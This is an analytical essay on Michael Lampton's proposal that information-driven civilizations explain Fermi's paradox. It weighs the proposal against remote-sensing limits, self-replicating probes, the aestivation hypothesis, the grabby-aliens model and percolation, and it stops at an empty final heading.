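# Michael Lampton's information-driven societies as an answer to Fermi's paradox

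## What is Lampton's answer to Fermi's question?

Fermi's paradox is that we see no sign of other civilizations, even though they could have arisen in many places and over a very long time. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked three colleagues, "Where is everybody?" The question hardly appeared in print for the next 25 years. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, Prantzos (2013) traces the earliest printed mention to a 1963 footnote by the astronomer Carl Sagan and says the question was revived in 1975, when David Viewing and Michael Hart took it up separately.

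Hart argued that if civilizations able to cross interstellar space were common and old, some should have reached Earth by now, and none is here. He sorted the possible explanations into four kinds: physical (space travel is too hard), sociological (they choose not to come), temporal (they have not had time) and the possibility that they have already visited. He rejected them all and concluded that ours is the first civilization in the Galaxy. In 1980 Frank Tipler addressed the objection that exploring so many stars would cost too much. He proposed self-replicating probes, uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts that Tipler thought a civilization would need to build only a few. Once one had copied itself in another system, the copying would continue "with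 no further expense to the original species", and the probes would fill the Galaxy in about 300 million years.

The paradox depends on a comparison of two time scales. In *Information-driven societies and Fermi's paradox*, Lampton (2013) says that the earliest civilizations could be 5 to 10 billion years old, and that exploring the Galaxy with hardware would take 1 to 100 million years. On these figures, the oldest civilization would have had time to explore the Galaxy between 50 and 10,000 times.

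Both ranges are roughly in line with other estimates. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a probe would cross the Galaxy's disk in about 10 million years at 1% of the speed of light, and in about a million years at 10%. Tipler's 300 million years falls outside Lampton's range but is still much shorter than 5 billion. The upper figure for the age of civilizations looks high. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, reports a calculation by Charles Lineweaver that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9.2 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 billion years. If civilizations take about 4.5 billion years to appear, as ours did, the oldest would now be around 5 billion years old, which is at the bottom of Lampton's range but still old enough to make the absence of visitors puzzling.

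Prantzos lists the assumptions behind the paradox: ours is not the only technological civilization in the Galaxy; it is typical, so it is neither the first, nor the most advanced, nor the only one that wants to explore; and interstellar travel is within reach of civilizations slightly ahead of ours, some of which have mastered it and begun to colonize. At least one of these must be false. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, challenge the first, arguing that once the scientific uncertainties are taken seriously, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone. Lampton accepts that old, curious civilizations exist, but denies that curiosity would make them travel.

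Michael Lampton (1941–2023) was a physicist at the Space Sciences Laboratory of the University of California, Berkeley. Spacefacts' *Biographies of U.S. Astronauts* lists him as a backup crew member for two Space Shuttle missions, but he never flew. He also worked on the search for alien signals. *The Berkeley Parasitic SETI Program* (Bowyer, Zeitlin and colleagues, 1983), which he co-wrote, described an automated system that looked for narrowband radio signals during a telescope's ordinary observations.

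### The argument in steps

Lampton offers no formal model. His reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Present-day physics is incomplete.
2. Civilizations far older than ours may therefore have far better remote sensing, meaning ways to learn about a place from the light or other signals that arrive from it, without going there.
3. Societies come to value information above goods and land. Lampton calls a society whose main activity and motive is gaining and using information an information-driven society.
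4. The change to such a society, which he calls the transition, takes centuries. That is very fast compared with interstellar expansion.
5. So a civilization old enough to have filled the Galaxy with starships or probes will have lost its reason to do so long before. It learns what it wants to know from home, and it launches no fleet.

In Hart's classification, this is a sociological explanation, though it depends on a guess about physics. Lampton says the transition is not a technological singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence that some writers expect, and he does not discuss AI.

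Lampton draws his evidence from human history. He illustrates the pace of change with the 400 years since Galileo, a very short time compared with even the lowest estimate for exploring the Galaxy. He also notes that the great fortunes have moved to the information sector, which he takes as a sign that what people value has changed. His example for trade is tea. A society that knows enough can make tea from local matter, so nobody has a reason to ship it across an ocean. There should be even less reason to ship goods between stars, where freight is far slower and more expensive.

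The tea example seems the strongest of these. Information is much cheaper to send than cargo, and a civilization that can assemble anything from the atoms around it has little need for interstellar trade. The premises about physics are harder to assess because they depend on discoveries that nobody on Earth has made. It is reasonable to think physics is incomplete, but the missing part could as easily help with travel as with seeing distant planets, or with neither. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (Corbet 2025), which is not about Lampton, starts from the contrary assumption of "radical mundanity", that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilizations with modest technology. Anyone who finds that assumption more natural will not need Lampton's first two premises, and will explain the absence of visitors by what civilizations cannot do.

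### Does the transition come soon enough?

Lampton's argument relies heavily on comparing a transition that takes centuries with an expansion that takes millions of years, but this comparison doesn't show that a civilization would change before launching probes. Suppose a civilization becomes able to launch a self-replicating probe at time *L* and completes its transition at time *T*, and the probes take time *G* to fill the Galaxy. Since *G* is at least a million years and the transition takes only centuries, the society will probably have changed before the expansion is finished (*T* < *L* + *G*). But for no fleet to be launched, the transition has to come before the launch (*T* < *L*), and the size of *G* has no bearing on that.

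The difference matters because Tipler's probes can keep copying themselves even if nobody at home values conquest, trade or anything else. If a society launches a probe at 1% of the speed of light at the start of a 400-year transition, the probe will have travelled four light-years by the end of it, about the distance to the nearest star, and will be ready to start copying itself.

The changed society might be able to call the probes back. In Ivliev's picture of a slow and careful expansion, the launching civilization keeps the power to shut down each of its outposts, and a radio order travels a hundred times faster than a probe at 1% of light speed. But the builders would have to design for this in advance, and their descendants would have to want to use it. An information-driven society seems to have little reason to stop probes that are gathering information.

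Lampton's abstract mentions fleets of starships and self-replicating probes together, but his comparison of time scales explains the absence of settlers much better than the absence of probes. A colony is a society, so it can go through its own transition to being information-driven. If a voyage of ten light-years takes a thousand years, the settlers may well make that transition before they are ready to send out ships of their own, and settlement would then die out after a few steps.

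There is also some support for the order of events Lampton needs, because human wealth moved into information well before anyone could build a self-replicating probe. If such probes are always much harder to make than an information economy, *T* may come before *L* in most civilizations, but that premise needs its own evidence. Humanity, the only case we have, gives mixed evidence. Since the 1970s, during the shift to information that Lampton describes, people have launched five spacecraft on paths out of the Solar System. These craft are very slow and cannot copy themselves, so they don't contradict his conclusion. But people sent them to gather information, because a camera near Neptune can record details that a telescope on Earth cannot.

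### Does an information economy want less matter?

The other weak step is the inference that a society will lose interest in territory and raw materials as its information sector grows. The great fortunes show where profits are high, but they are weak evidence of how much steel, land or electricity a society uses. Even a sector's share of the economy is a poor guide to this. If information grows from a tenth of an economy to half of it while the economy grows tenfold, everything outside the information sector has still grown more than fivefold.

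The information sector also uses matter and energy, and lately a great deal of both. Ivliev collects some of the industry's announced plans. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI presented a chip plant meant to produce a terawatt of computing capacity a year, about 80% of it for use in orbit. In June SpaceX showed a satellite that would carry about 120 kilowatts of computing, ahead of a filing for as many as a million of them. Longer-range plans include making solar panels and radiators on the Moon. These are targets, and the companies may miss them by a wide margin. But they count against the idea that an information economy would not expand into space, because the demand for computing is the reason for seeking matter and sunlight there.

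A defender of Lampton could reply that the Moon is not another star, and that a civilization could expand its computing enormously without leaving its own star system. A million such satellites would draw about 120 gigawatts, and the Sun gives out some 3 million billion times as much. But at 2% growth a year, demand would overtake the Sun's whole output in about 1,800 years. For Lampton's answer to hold over billions of years, demand must level off. A shift from goods to information does not by itself give a reason to expect that, because goods made from local matter, such as tea, still take matter.

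### What follows, and for which paradox

In his abstract, Lampton concludes that voyages across the Galaxy are unnecessary if advanced technology generally allows remote sensing over long distances, and if civilizations want information and care little for conquest or commerce. This claim is modest and quite plausible. It is harder to conclude that no such voyages happened, since a single civilization that travels anyway would make that false. Good remote sensing might even encourage travel. Ivliev points out that a civilization with good instruments may know which nearby systems are worth visiting, which makes sending a probe more worthwhile.

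Prantzos, whose paper Lampton cites, also starts from a wish for knowledge, but he concludes that for a civilization that lasts long enough, colonizing the Galaxy is the only reasonable way to learn about other life. He considers civilizations that hope to find one another by radio. If only a few hundred exist at a time, they are thousands of light-years apart, and each must keep transmitting for more than 10,000 years before two neighbours can exchange a single message. If they are rarer still, one could listen for millions of years and hear nothing, because nobody else is there. Lampton disagrees with Prantzos more about instruments than about motives. Prantzos's listeners need someone else to transmit, while Lampton's observers can study a planet whose inhabitants have never built a radio, or one with no inhabitants at all. If they can do that, much of the reason to travel disappears.

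Even if both conditions hold, Lampton answers only part of the question. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) lists several versions of the paradox from Ćirković's book *The Great Silence*. The narrowest concerns the absence of alien activity on Earth, a wider one its absence from the Solar System, and the strongest the absence of detectable traces anywhere in the observable universe. If civilizations never launch anything, that explains the first two. They could still leak radio signals or build something large enough for us to see, so the strongest version needs a further explanation.

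The only commentary that discusses the paper at any length is The Occasional Informationist's June 2014 blog post, *The Fermi paradox and the information society*. The writer summarizes Lampton sympathetically and adds that information-driven societies might communicate by means far more directed and less leaky than radio or lasers, in which case we would have no hope of overhearing them. The writer acknowledges that Lampton does not suggest this himself.

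Scholars have otherwise paid the paper little attention. Ćirković includes it in a list of recent work on the paradox, and Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020), in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, cite it in passing among "alternative scenarios" to the scarcity of life. Neither assesses the argument. The blog post does identify a limit. As the writer describes Lampton's idea, a society would turn what it senses into an almost perfect immersive simulation and "go" to a distant planet that way. But unless its instruments can gather information faster than light, it would see the planet as it was in the past, just as an observer a thousand light-years away would now see the Earth of a thousand years ago.

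## Can a civilization gather and process all the information it wants from home?

The answer depends on what "information" means. Lampton means knowledge of distant places, such as what a planet's surface looks like and whether anything lives on it, but the word can also mean the data that computers store and process, whatever its subject. A civilization's instruments determine how much it can learn about the Galaxy from home. Even after learning all it cares to know, it might still want more computation, and the amount it can do at home depends on its supply of energy and matter.

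### How big would the telescope have to be?

Take a planet 10 parsecs away, or about 33 light-years. That is close by, since the Galaxy's disk is about 100,000 light-years across. Light spreads slightly when it passes through any opening, which blurs fine detail, and a wider telescope blurs it less. To make out detail of size *x* at distance *d*, in light of wavelength λ, a telescope needs a width of about

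*D* = 1.22 λ*d* / *x*.

In green light, with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, seeing detail of 1 km requires a telescope about 190,000 km wide, half the distance to the Moon. An array of smaller mirrors spread over that width can match the sharpness of a single mirror of that size if it combines their light precisely enough. Seeing detail of 1 metre requires mirrors spread over about 1.3 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

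Spacing the mirrors farther apart sharpens the image but doesn't collect more light. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculates that a fully lit copy of the Earth at 10 parsecs would deliver 0.00078 photons per second for each square metre of mirror and each nanometre of bandwidth. Over a band 500 nanometres wide, each square metre of mirror would receive 0.39 photons per second from the whole planet, and about one part in 10¹⁴ of those would come from one square metre of ground. To catch one photon per second from that square metre of ground, the mirrors would need a total area of about 3 × 10¹⁴ square metres, more than half the surface area of the Earth.

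An old civilization could probably find the material. Covering that area with film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would take roughly 400 million tonnes, the mass of a rocky asteroid about 700 metres across. Alignment looks harder, because Turyshev puts the tolerance for space arrays at about 5 nanometres, even for mirrors at most 100 km apart.

A probe avoids both problems by going closer. From an orbit 400 km above the planet, a mirror 25 cm wide can resolve details 1 metre across. A 10 kg probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about half a day. Launch losses and braking would add a great deal to that, but even if they raised the energy needed a thousandfold, the same power station could supply it in a year and a half.

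The comparison is somewhat unfair to the telescope, which can turn to another planet when it has finished with the first, while the probe takes about 3,300 years to arrive. Turyshev also doubts that any small probe could do the job, but the calculation assumes a flyby at 20% of light speed. At that speed, the probe would have only about ten minutes near the planet, dust would hit it hard, and a laser 1 cm wide would send back less than one bit per second from the nearest star. A slower probe that stopped at the planet would have enough time there, and dust would do less damage on the way. Its transmissions would still be too slow, so it would probably have to build a larger transmitter from local material. That would be difficult, but a self-replicating probe would need to be able to build with local material anyway.

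### The Sun as a telescope

Under known physics, the Sun could serve as a far better instrument than any mirror. Its gravity bends passing light, so light from a distant planet comes to a focus along a line on the far side of the Sun. The line begins about 548 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A telescope there would see the planet's light as a thin ring around the Sun.

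Turyshev (2026), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, simulates what a 1-metre telescope at 650 AU could recover from an Earth-sized planet 30 parsecs away. The planet's image there is 1.3 km wide. The telescope has to move through the image, measuring the brightness of the ring that the planet's light forms around the Sun at 128 × 128 points about 10 metres apart. Software then reconstructs a map from these measurements. The simulated map shows detail of 200 to 230 km. One pass takes 341 days of observing. Seeing past moving clouds takes 16 passes, or about 15 years for one telescope and 341 days for sixteen.

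These figures assume the engineering works, which Turyshev does not claim. The Sun's outer atmosphere contributes about 77,000 times as much light to each measurement as the planet does, so the craft would have to correct for that light to better than one part in a million.

The time needed to image a distant planet rises steeply with sharpness. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) apply an earlier formula to a planet at 10 parsecs and find that an image 128 pixels wide takes 3 days, one of 256 pixels takes half a year, and one of 512 pixels takes 33 years. Each doubling of the sharpness multiplies the time by about 64. If that continued, a single telescope would need some 8 billion years to map the planet at 1 km. A million telescopes sharing the work could finish in about 8,000 years, but a probe launched at 1% of light speed would arrive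 long before then.

Each telescope could also study only one system, or a few that lie close together in the sky, because a craft at 650 AU would have to move about 11 AU sideways to switch to a star one degree away. Surveying the Galaxy this way would therefore require an enormous fleet, although the fleet would stay close to home, within about 0.25% of the distance to the nearest star.

Even that distance is hard to cover. In *Propulsion Trades for a 2035–2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission*, Turyshev (2026) finds that a craft with a nuclear reactor and electric engines would take at least 27 to 33 years to reach 650 AU. Arriving in 20 years would require averaging 154 km per second, and at that speed a craft would take a little over 8,000 years to reach the nearest star. A civilization that used its own star as a lens to observe the Galaxy would already have much of what it needs to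 travel between stars.

### What light leaves out

Even the sharpest telescope cannot gather some kinds of information. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assessed what planned and proposed observatories could detect on ten imagined versions of the Earth a thousand years from now. In two of them, telescopes would find only a modest rise in carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which might not convince anyone that the planet had technology. A visiting spacecraft might be the only way to be sure. A telescope also cannot drill through ice, sequence a microbe or pick up a signal that travels by cable.

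A probe's report travels home at the speed of light, so it is as old on arrival as a telescope's picture of the same moment. The probe's advantage is that it can examine things hidden from a telescope, such as the ground under a rock.

Lampton's answer to these problems is undiscovered physics, which has some historical support. Nobody in Galileo's time could have guessed that the Sun might serve as a lens. Relativity revealed this, and it also set a limit on how fast anything can travel. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, they will help civilizations observe from home more than they help them travel.

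But they may help travellers just as much, and a probe at 1% of light speed already needs only engineering, since it breaks no known law. To take metre-scale pictures of a large part of the Galaxy from home, a civilization would need either absurdly large arrays or some carrier of information other than light, and nobody knows whether such a carrier exists. Like the transition, the discovery of that carrier would have to come before the first launch.

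### Curiosity as a reason to travel

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane starts from premises very close to Lampton's but concludes that probes would spread all over the Galaxy. Lane expects an advanced civilization to meet its material needs at home by recycling, substituting one material for another and mining around its own star. Like Lampton, Lane sees no point in shipping goods between stars. Lane considers information the only resource worth fetching from another star, because it weighs almost nothing.

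But Lane thinks telescopes would not be enough. Probes can take physical samples, see features that astronomers cannot and tap communications. One of Lane's examples is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his clothes. A planet without hooked seeds might never produce anything like it. By the formula above, a telescope would have to be a fifth of a light-year wide to see a hook a tenth of a millimetre wide from 10 parsecs away.

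Lane sketches a possible programme in which a civilization near the Galaxy's centre launches 50 probes at 1% of light speed. Each probe makes ten more, and after three rounds of copying, within about 5 million years, there is a probe at the middle of every region 200 light-years across. The arithmetic is a little off, since three rounds give about 50,000 probes and even a single layer of such regions would take more than 200,000, but a fourth round would make up the shortfall.

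The hypothesis explains the silence by assuming that Lane's civilization also wants to protect itself. It fears rivals, so it hides, sends no greetings and founds few colonies. The hypothesis also assumes that the probes are there, possibly close to Earth, but that we do not notice them. Readers have good reason to find this unconvincing, because it assumes a lot without evidence of a single probe.

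The argument from curiosity seems more damaging to Lampton, and it does not depend on the hiding. If a civilization wants information above everything else, and some of that information is available only on the spot, then its main motive gives it a reason to send probes. Lampton can avoid this conclusion only if remote sensing becomes so good that very little is left to fetch, or if the civilization stops caring about what remains.

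### Waiting for a colder universe

Computation raises a different problem, because a civilization cannot get more of it just by building better instruments. It needs energy, and there is a minimum price. Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* gives off at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most of this cost in principle, by working in reversible steps that erase nothing. But errors creep into any machine, and correcting them means erasing bits, so even an ideal computer eventually has to pay.

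Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, base an explanation of Fermi's paradox on this limit. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 K, and at that temperature erasing a bit requires 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 × 10¹² years, a hundred times the present age of the universe, it will fall below a floor of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K set by the accelerating expansion. Erasing a bit will then require 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so each joule will erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today.

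A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore save its energy and sleep until the universe was cold. This strategy is called aestivation, after animals that sleep through a hot summer. By the paper's estimate, converting the Earth's mass to energy in that era would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe now.

The sleepers have to expand first, however. They need raw material, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant clusters of galaxies permanently out of reach, so they lose whatever they do not claim early. They also have to expand if they are to explain the paradox, because a civilization asleep around its own star leaves the rest of the Galaxy free for anyone else. Sandberg and colleagues accept that sleepers who never expand are "entirely possible", but say that they would not answer Fermi's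 question. In their picture, the sleepers expand briefly, take control of a large region, and leave machines on guard to keep others from using it up.

In a footnote, they consider a society much like Lampton's. Because a civilization could do a lot with little matter in a cold universe, those with limited wants might stay at home and wait, and these "might be common". But the authors do not think this explains the silence, because impatient civilizations could exist alongside the patient ones, and we could see those. They add that staying at home is risky if another civilization is expanding.

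They also suggest that advanced civilizations have mostly "seen it all" in the present universe and would learn little more by staying awake. This separates the two senses of information, because the desire for knowledge may run out, which would support Lampton's answer, while the desire for computation continues.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think the case for sleeping rests on a mistake in thermodynamics. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer and into something else. The universe today is full of matter that has not reached its maximum entropy, and a civilization can put the disorder there. Sandberg and colleagues assume instead that it has to go into the background radiation, where the energy needed to put it there depends on the temperature.

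Suppose a civilization has two blocks of matter, one hot and one cold. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasure of bits and move the entropy into the colder block until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits the civilization can erase this way depends only on how far the blocks are from their maximum entropy at the start. It does not depend on the temperature of the sky, so the civilization loses nothing by using this resource now.

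Waiting begins to help only when a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a single temperature. What remains to exploit is the difference between that matter, at temperature *T*_R, and the sky, at temperature *T*. If the matter has heat capacity *C*, the most bits it can erase is

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*_R/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*_R/*T*)).

With matter at 300 K and the sky at 3 K, the second bracket is about 94. If the civilization waits until the sky has cooled to 0.03 K, the bracket rises to about 9,990, a gain of roughly a hundredfold.

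Even then, the civilization could avoid waiting by building an insulated box, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using that as a fresh place to put entropy. It could repeat this for as long as it could find material for boxes, which would give it a use for matter that is otherwise thermally dead. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilization another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

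They use a simplified model and say that a more realistic cosmology might change the result for the far future. But their main point, which requires only that entropy can go somewhere other than the sky, looks sound. It removes the reason to sleep, but a civilization that wants all the computation it can get still has a reason to expand. Such a civilization should be active and spreading now, which makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of one.

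### How much is enough?

Much depends on whether a civilization's wants have a limit. If a civilization surrounded a star like the Sun with computers at the Earth's distance, they would run at about 390 K and could erase up to 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Shared among ten billion inhabitants, that is 10³⁷ bits a second each. It is hard to think of anything a person might want to know or experience that would require that much, so a society with wants on a human scale could meet them with one star.

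Even information-driven societies would have to move to a new star at least once if they lived long enough, though that is far less than filling the Galaxy. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so if a civilization takes 4.5 billion years to appear, the oldest ones in Lampton's range will have outlived their first star.

By contrast, a civilization that wants as much computation as possible would value a second star about as much as the first, and the hundred-billionth about as much again. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this holds for knowledge too, since a civilization whose goal is knowledge can always use more resources to produce and store it. They make an exception for a civilization that values something that must be shared across the whole of it, because distance is then a drawback when messages take so long to cross. They expect this to discourage expansion far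 beyond a supercluster of galaxies, which doesn't explain why our own Galaxy looks empty. A society that needed quick replies might stop much sooner, since sending a question to even the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years.

Lampton's argument works only if a society's wants are limited, or at least of a kind that distant resources cannot serve. A civilization that turned every star it could reach into computers would fit his description of an information-driven society just as well as one that stayed home and used telescopes.

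## What if only a few civilizations expand?

Even if Lampton is right that most civilizations satisfy their wants at home, a few that behaved differently could still fill the Galaxy, because self-replicating probes need only one successful launch. Every theory in which aliens choose not to travel faces this objection. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, criticize such theories for assuming a "uniformity of motive" among all the aliens who could expand or stop others from expanding. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calls the same mistake the "monocultural fallacy", the astronomer Jason Wright's term.

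### How rare must the exceptions be?

If *N* civilizations arise and each has an independent chance *p* of starting an expansion, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each of 1,000 civilizations has a 1% chance of expanding (*p* = 1%), the chance that none does is about one in 23,000. For that chance to be 50%, *p* would have to be about 0.07%.

The same calculation applies to groups within a civilization. If each of the 1,000 civilizations contains 100 groups able to launch a probe, there is an even chance that none will do so only if each group's chance of launching is about one in 144,000. The restraint also has to last for a civilization's whole life. Over a million years, a 0.07% total chance of launching a probe averages about seven in 100 million per century.

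These figures assume that each civilization's chance of expanding is independent of the others', which may not be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some fact about the universe keeps every civilization at home, and that otherwise each has a 1% chance of expanding. The chance of silence is then about 50%. So the objection is strong if civilizations stay home by preference, but weak if a law of nature keeps them there. Lampton's explanation relies on both. If undiscovered physics allows superb remote sensing, it does so everywhere, which makes travel unnecessary for observation but doesn't stop anyone from travelling for other reasons.

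### What might one expansion cost?

Lampton sets aside trade and conquest, but Armstrong and Sandberg mention others who might have reasons to expand, including groups that want to spread value through the universe, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and criminals or oppressed minorities who want to escape. A government might send probes ahead of the fugitives to cut them off. It might also expand to survive a nearby stellar explosion, or to keep a rival from expanding first.

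A small group could act on these motives only if launching took few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that it would, even for journeys to other galaxies. In their scheme, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire two probes at each of 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes and carries a 30-gram replicator. Nearly all of its mass is a fusion rocket and the fuel for slowing down. The whole programme takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which the swarm could supply in six hours. A group that controlled a millionth of the swarm's output could launch a pair of probes in under half a minute.

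Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can start an industry on an asteroid. With a 500-tonne replicator, closer to designs that engineers have worked out in some detail, the six hours become 11,400 years. "Eternity in six hours" also says that probes would struggle to get beyond the nearest galaxies if intergalactic space held ten times as much coarse dust as it assumes. But the objection to Lampton requires only one slow probe to a nearby star, which takes far fewer resources.

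If travel between galaxies is possible, *N* has to include civilizations in other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If each galaxy had held one civilization able to launch them, *p* would have to be about one in 3.7 million for there to be an even chance of no visitors.

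### The grabby aliens model

We can't get *p* and *N* from this arithmetic. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how common expanding civilizations are from what we can observe. They call a civilization grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps civilizations like ours from arising there. All others are quiet, whether they die young or live for billions of years around one star, as Lampton's societies might.

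In the model, grabby civilizations appear at random places and spread at one constant speed until they meet each other. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilization rises with time, how often such civilizations appear overall, and how fast they expand.

The steepness comes from the number of "hard steps" in evolution. A hard step is a change that life needs to reach our level but that takes, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet needs *n* of them, its chance of completing them all by time *T* rises in proportion to *T*ⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, so the gaps in Earth's history roughly indicate how many there were. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which suggests about 12 steps, while the roughly 1.1 billion years that complex life has left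 here suggest about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate for the power in the model and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

The model uses today's date to estimate how often grabby civilizations appear. Humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, so the model treats the present as a typical date for such a civilization to begin. The estimate of their speed is based on the fact that we see none in the sky. If they expanded slowly, they would have had time to appear as regions wider than the full Moon. Fast ones would arrive soon after their light, leaving little time to see them. The model therefore implies that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

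They offer the model to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilization. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1% of all the civilizations that would ever appear if nothing prevented later ones. But grabby civilizations fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, so any civilization that finds an empty sky must have arrived early. In the model, grabby civilizations already hold an estimated 40 to 50% of the universe, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

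### How many quiet civilizations for each grabby one?

*R* is the number of quiet civilizations for each grabby one. At the middle estimate of six, Hanson and colleagues find that *R* must be over 10,000 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy. If quiet civilizations last a million years each, *R* must be over 10 million before we should expect one to be active there now.

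Lampton's societies could last much longer than that. A civilization that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist at any given moment, so the required ratio falls to about a million for lifetimes of 10 million years and about 100,000 for lifetimes of 100 million. It approaches 10,000 for lifetimes of billions of years, because most of the civilizations that ever arose would still exist. Even then, we could expect one other information-driven society in the Galaxy only if the transition prevented expansion in all but about one case in 10,000.

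That figure assumes expansion at close to the speed of light. At half that speed, the required ratio is eight times smaller, or about one exception in 1,250. It would still be hard for a change in what people value to leave so few exceptions.

If the ratio were lower, information-driven societies could still exist, but they would probably be in other galaxies. Ours would be silent because nobody else lived in it. Lampton could then be right about how old civilizations behave, but the absence of visitors would have a simpler explanation.

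### How reliable is the ratio?

The model depends heavily on hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that there were any. They suggest that complex cells and animals appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for them. Once it was, something like humanity may have been likely to evolve. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have disproved the older model.

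If they are right, planets around long-lived stars lose much of their advantage, and our early date may need no special explanation. Our date is also less puzzling if planets around small stars are rarely habitable. Hanson and colleagues accept that we would not look very early if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years. But this doesn't help Lampton much, because if intelligent life is a probable outcome, there are more civilizations, and a larger *N* makes it less likely that all of them stay home.

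Kipping uses a simpler model without hard steps and still finds that very few expansions would be enough to fill much of the universe. In this model, something that spreads by itself starts in a random galaxy and makes every place it reaches unfit for observers like us. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would have been enough.

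A better reply for Lampton's defenders is the self-indication assumption, which treats our own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers like us. Hanson and colleagues note that this raises the probability of each value of *R* in proportion to *R*. If a ratio of 1,000 initially seemed a thousand times likelier than a ratio of a million, the two would become equally likely. Ratios above 10,000 then seem much less implausible. However, the assumption favours quiet civilizations of every kind, including those that destroy themselves before they can build a probe, so it doesn't support Lampton's information-driven societies in particular.

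The assumption can also support the opposite conclusion. Kipping in effect holds fixed the share of civilizations that expand and varies how often civilizations arise. There are few observers if civilizations arise rarely, and also few if they arise often, because the universe then fills up. The assumption then favours a universe about 63% full. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* adds that Hanson's group implicitly relied on a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Philosophers have not settled which principle is right, so it seems best to treat the 10,000 as a rough, model-dependent guide.

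### Could an expansion stall?

Perhaps expanding civilizations eventually stop spreading. Kipping cites a 1998 suggestion by Geoffrey Landis that settlement might spread like a liquid seeping through porous rock, a process called percolation. If only some colonies send out new ones, large regions can remain empty, and we might live in one of them.

This fits Lampton's proposal quite well, because the transition he describes gives colonies a reason to stop expanding. Suppose each settlement that wants to expand founds five others, and each of those has a 16% chance of wanting to expand too. Each expanding settlement then produces, on average, 0.8 new expanding settlements, so the expansion dies out. In this example the transition has to stop only 84% of new settlements, which is far easier to believe than 99.99%.

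But the stalling depends on many generations, each with a chance to lose interest. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, the first civilization aims at almost every target directly, and two or three rounds of copying are enough. Machines may also have fewer requirements than settlers for where they stop, as Kipping points out, and their goals need not change. Even for settlers, the evidence is mixed. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, cite simulations in which ships with short ranges and infrequent launches still spread technology throughout a galaxy in roughly 1 to 100 million years.

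*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives an economic reason why expansion might stall. Exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilization, and slower-growing ones could exist without our noticing. Such a limit is plausible for growth of 2% a year. But a civilization that doubled its number of stars every 2.7 million years would go from one star to 100 billion in 100 million years. That is about 0.00003% a year, and it is hard to see why a civilization could not sustain it while new stars were within reach.

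### Could one civilization restrain the rest?

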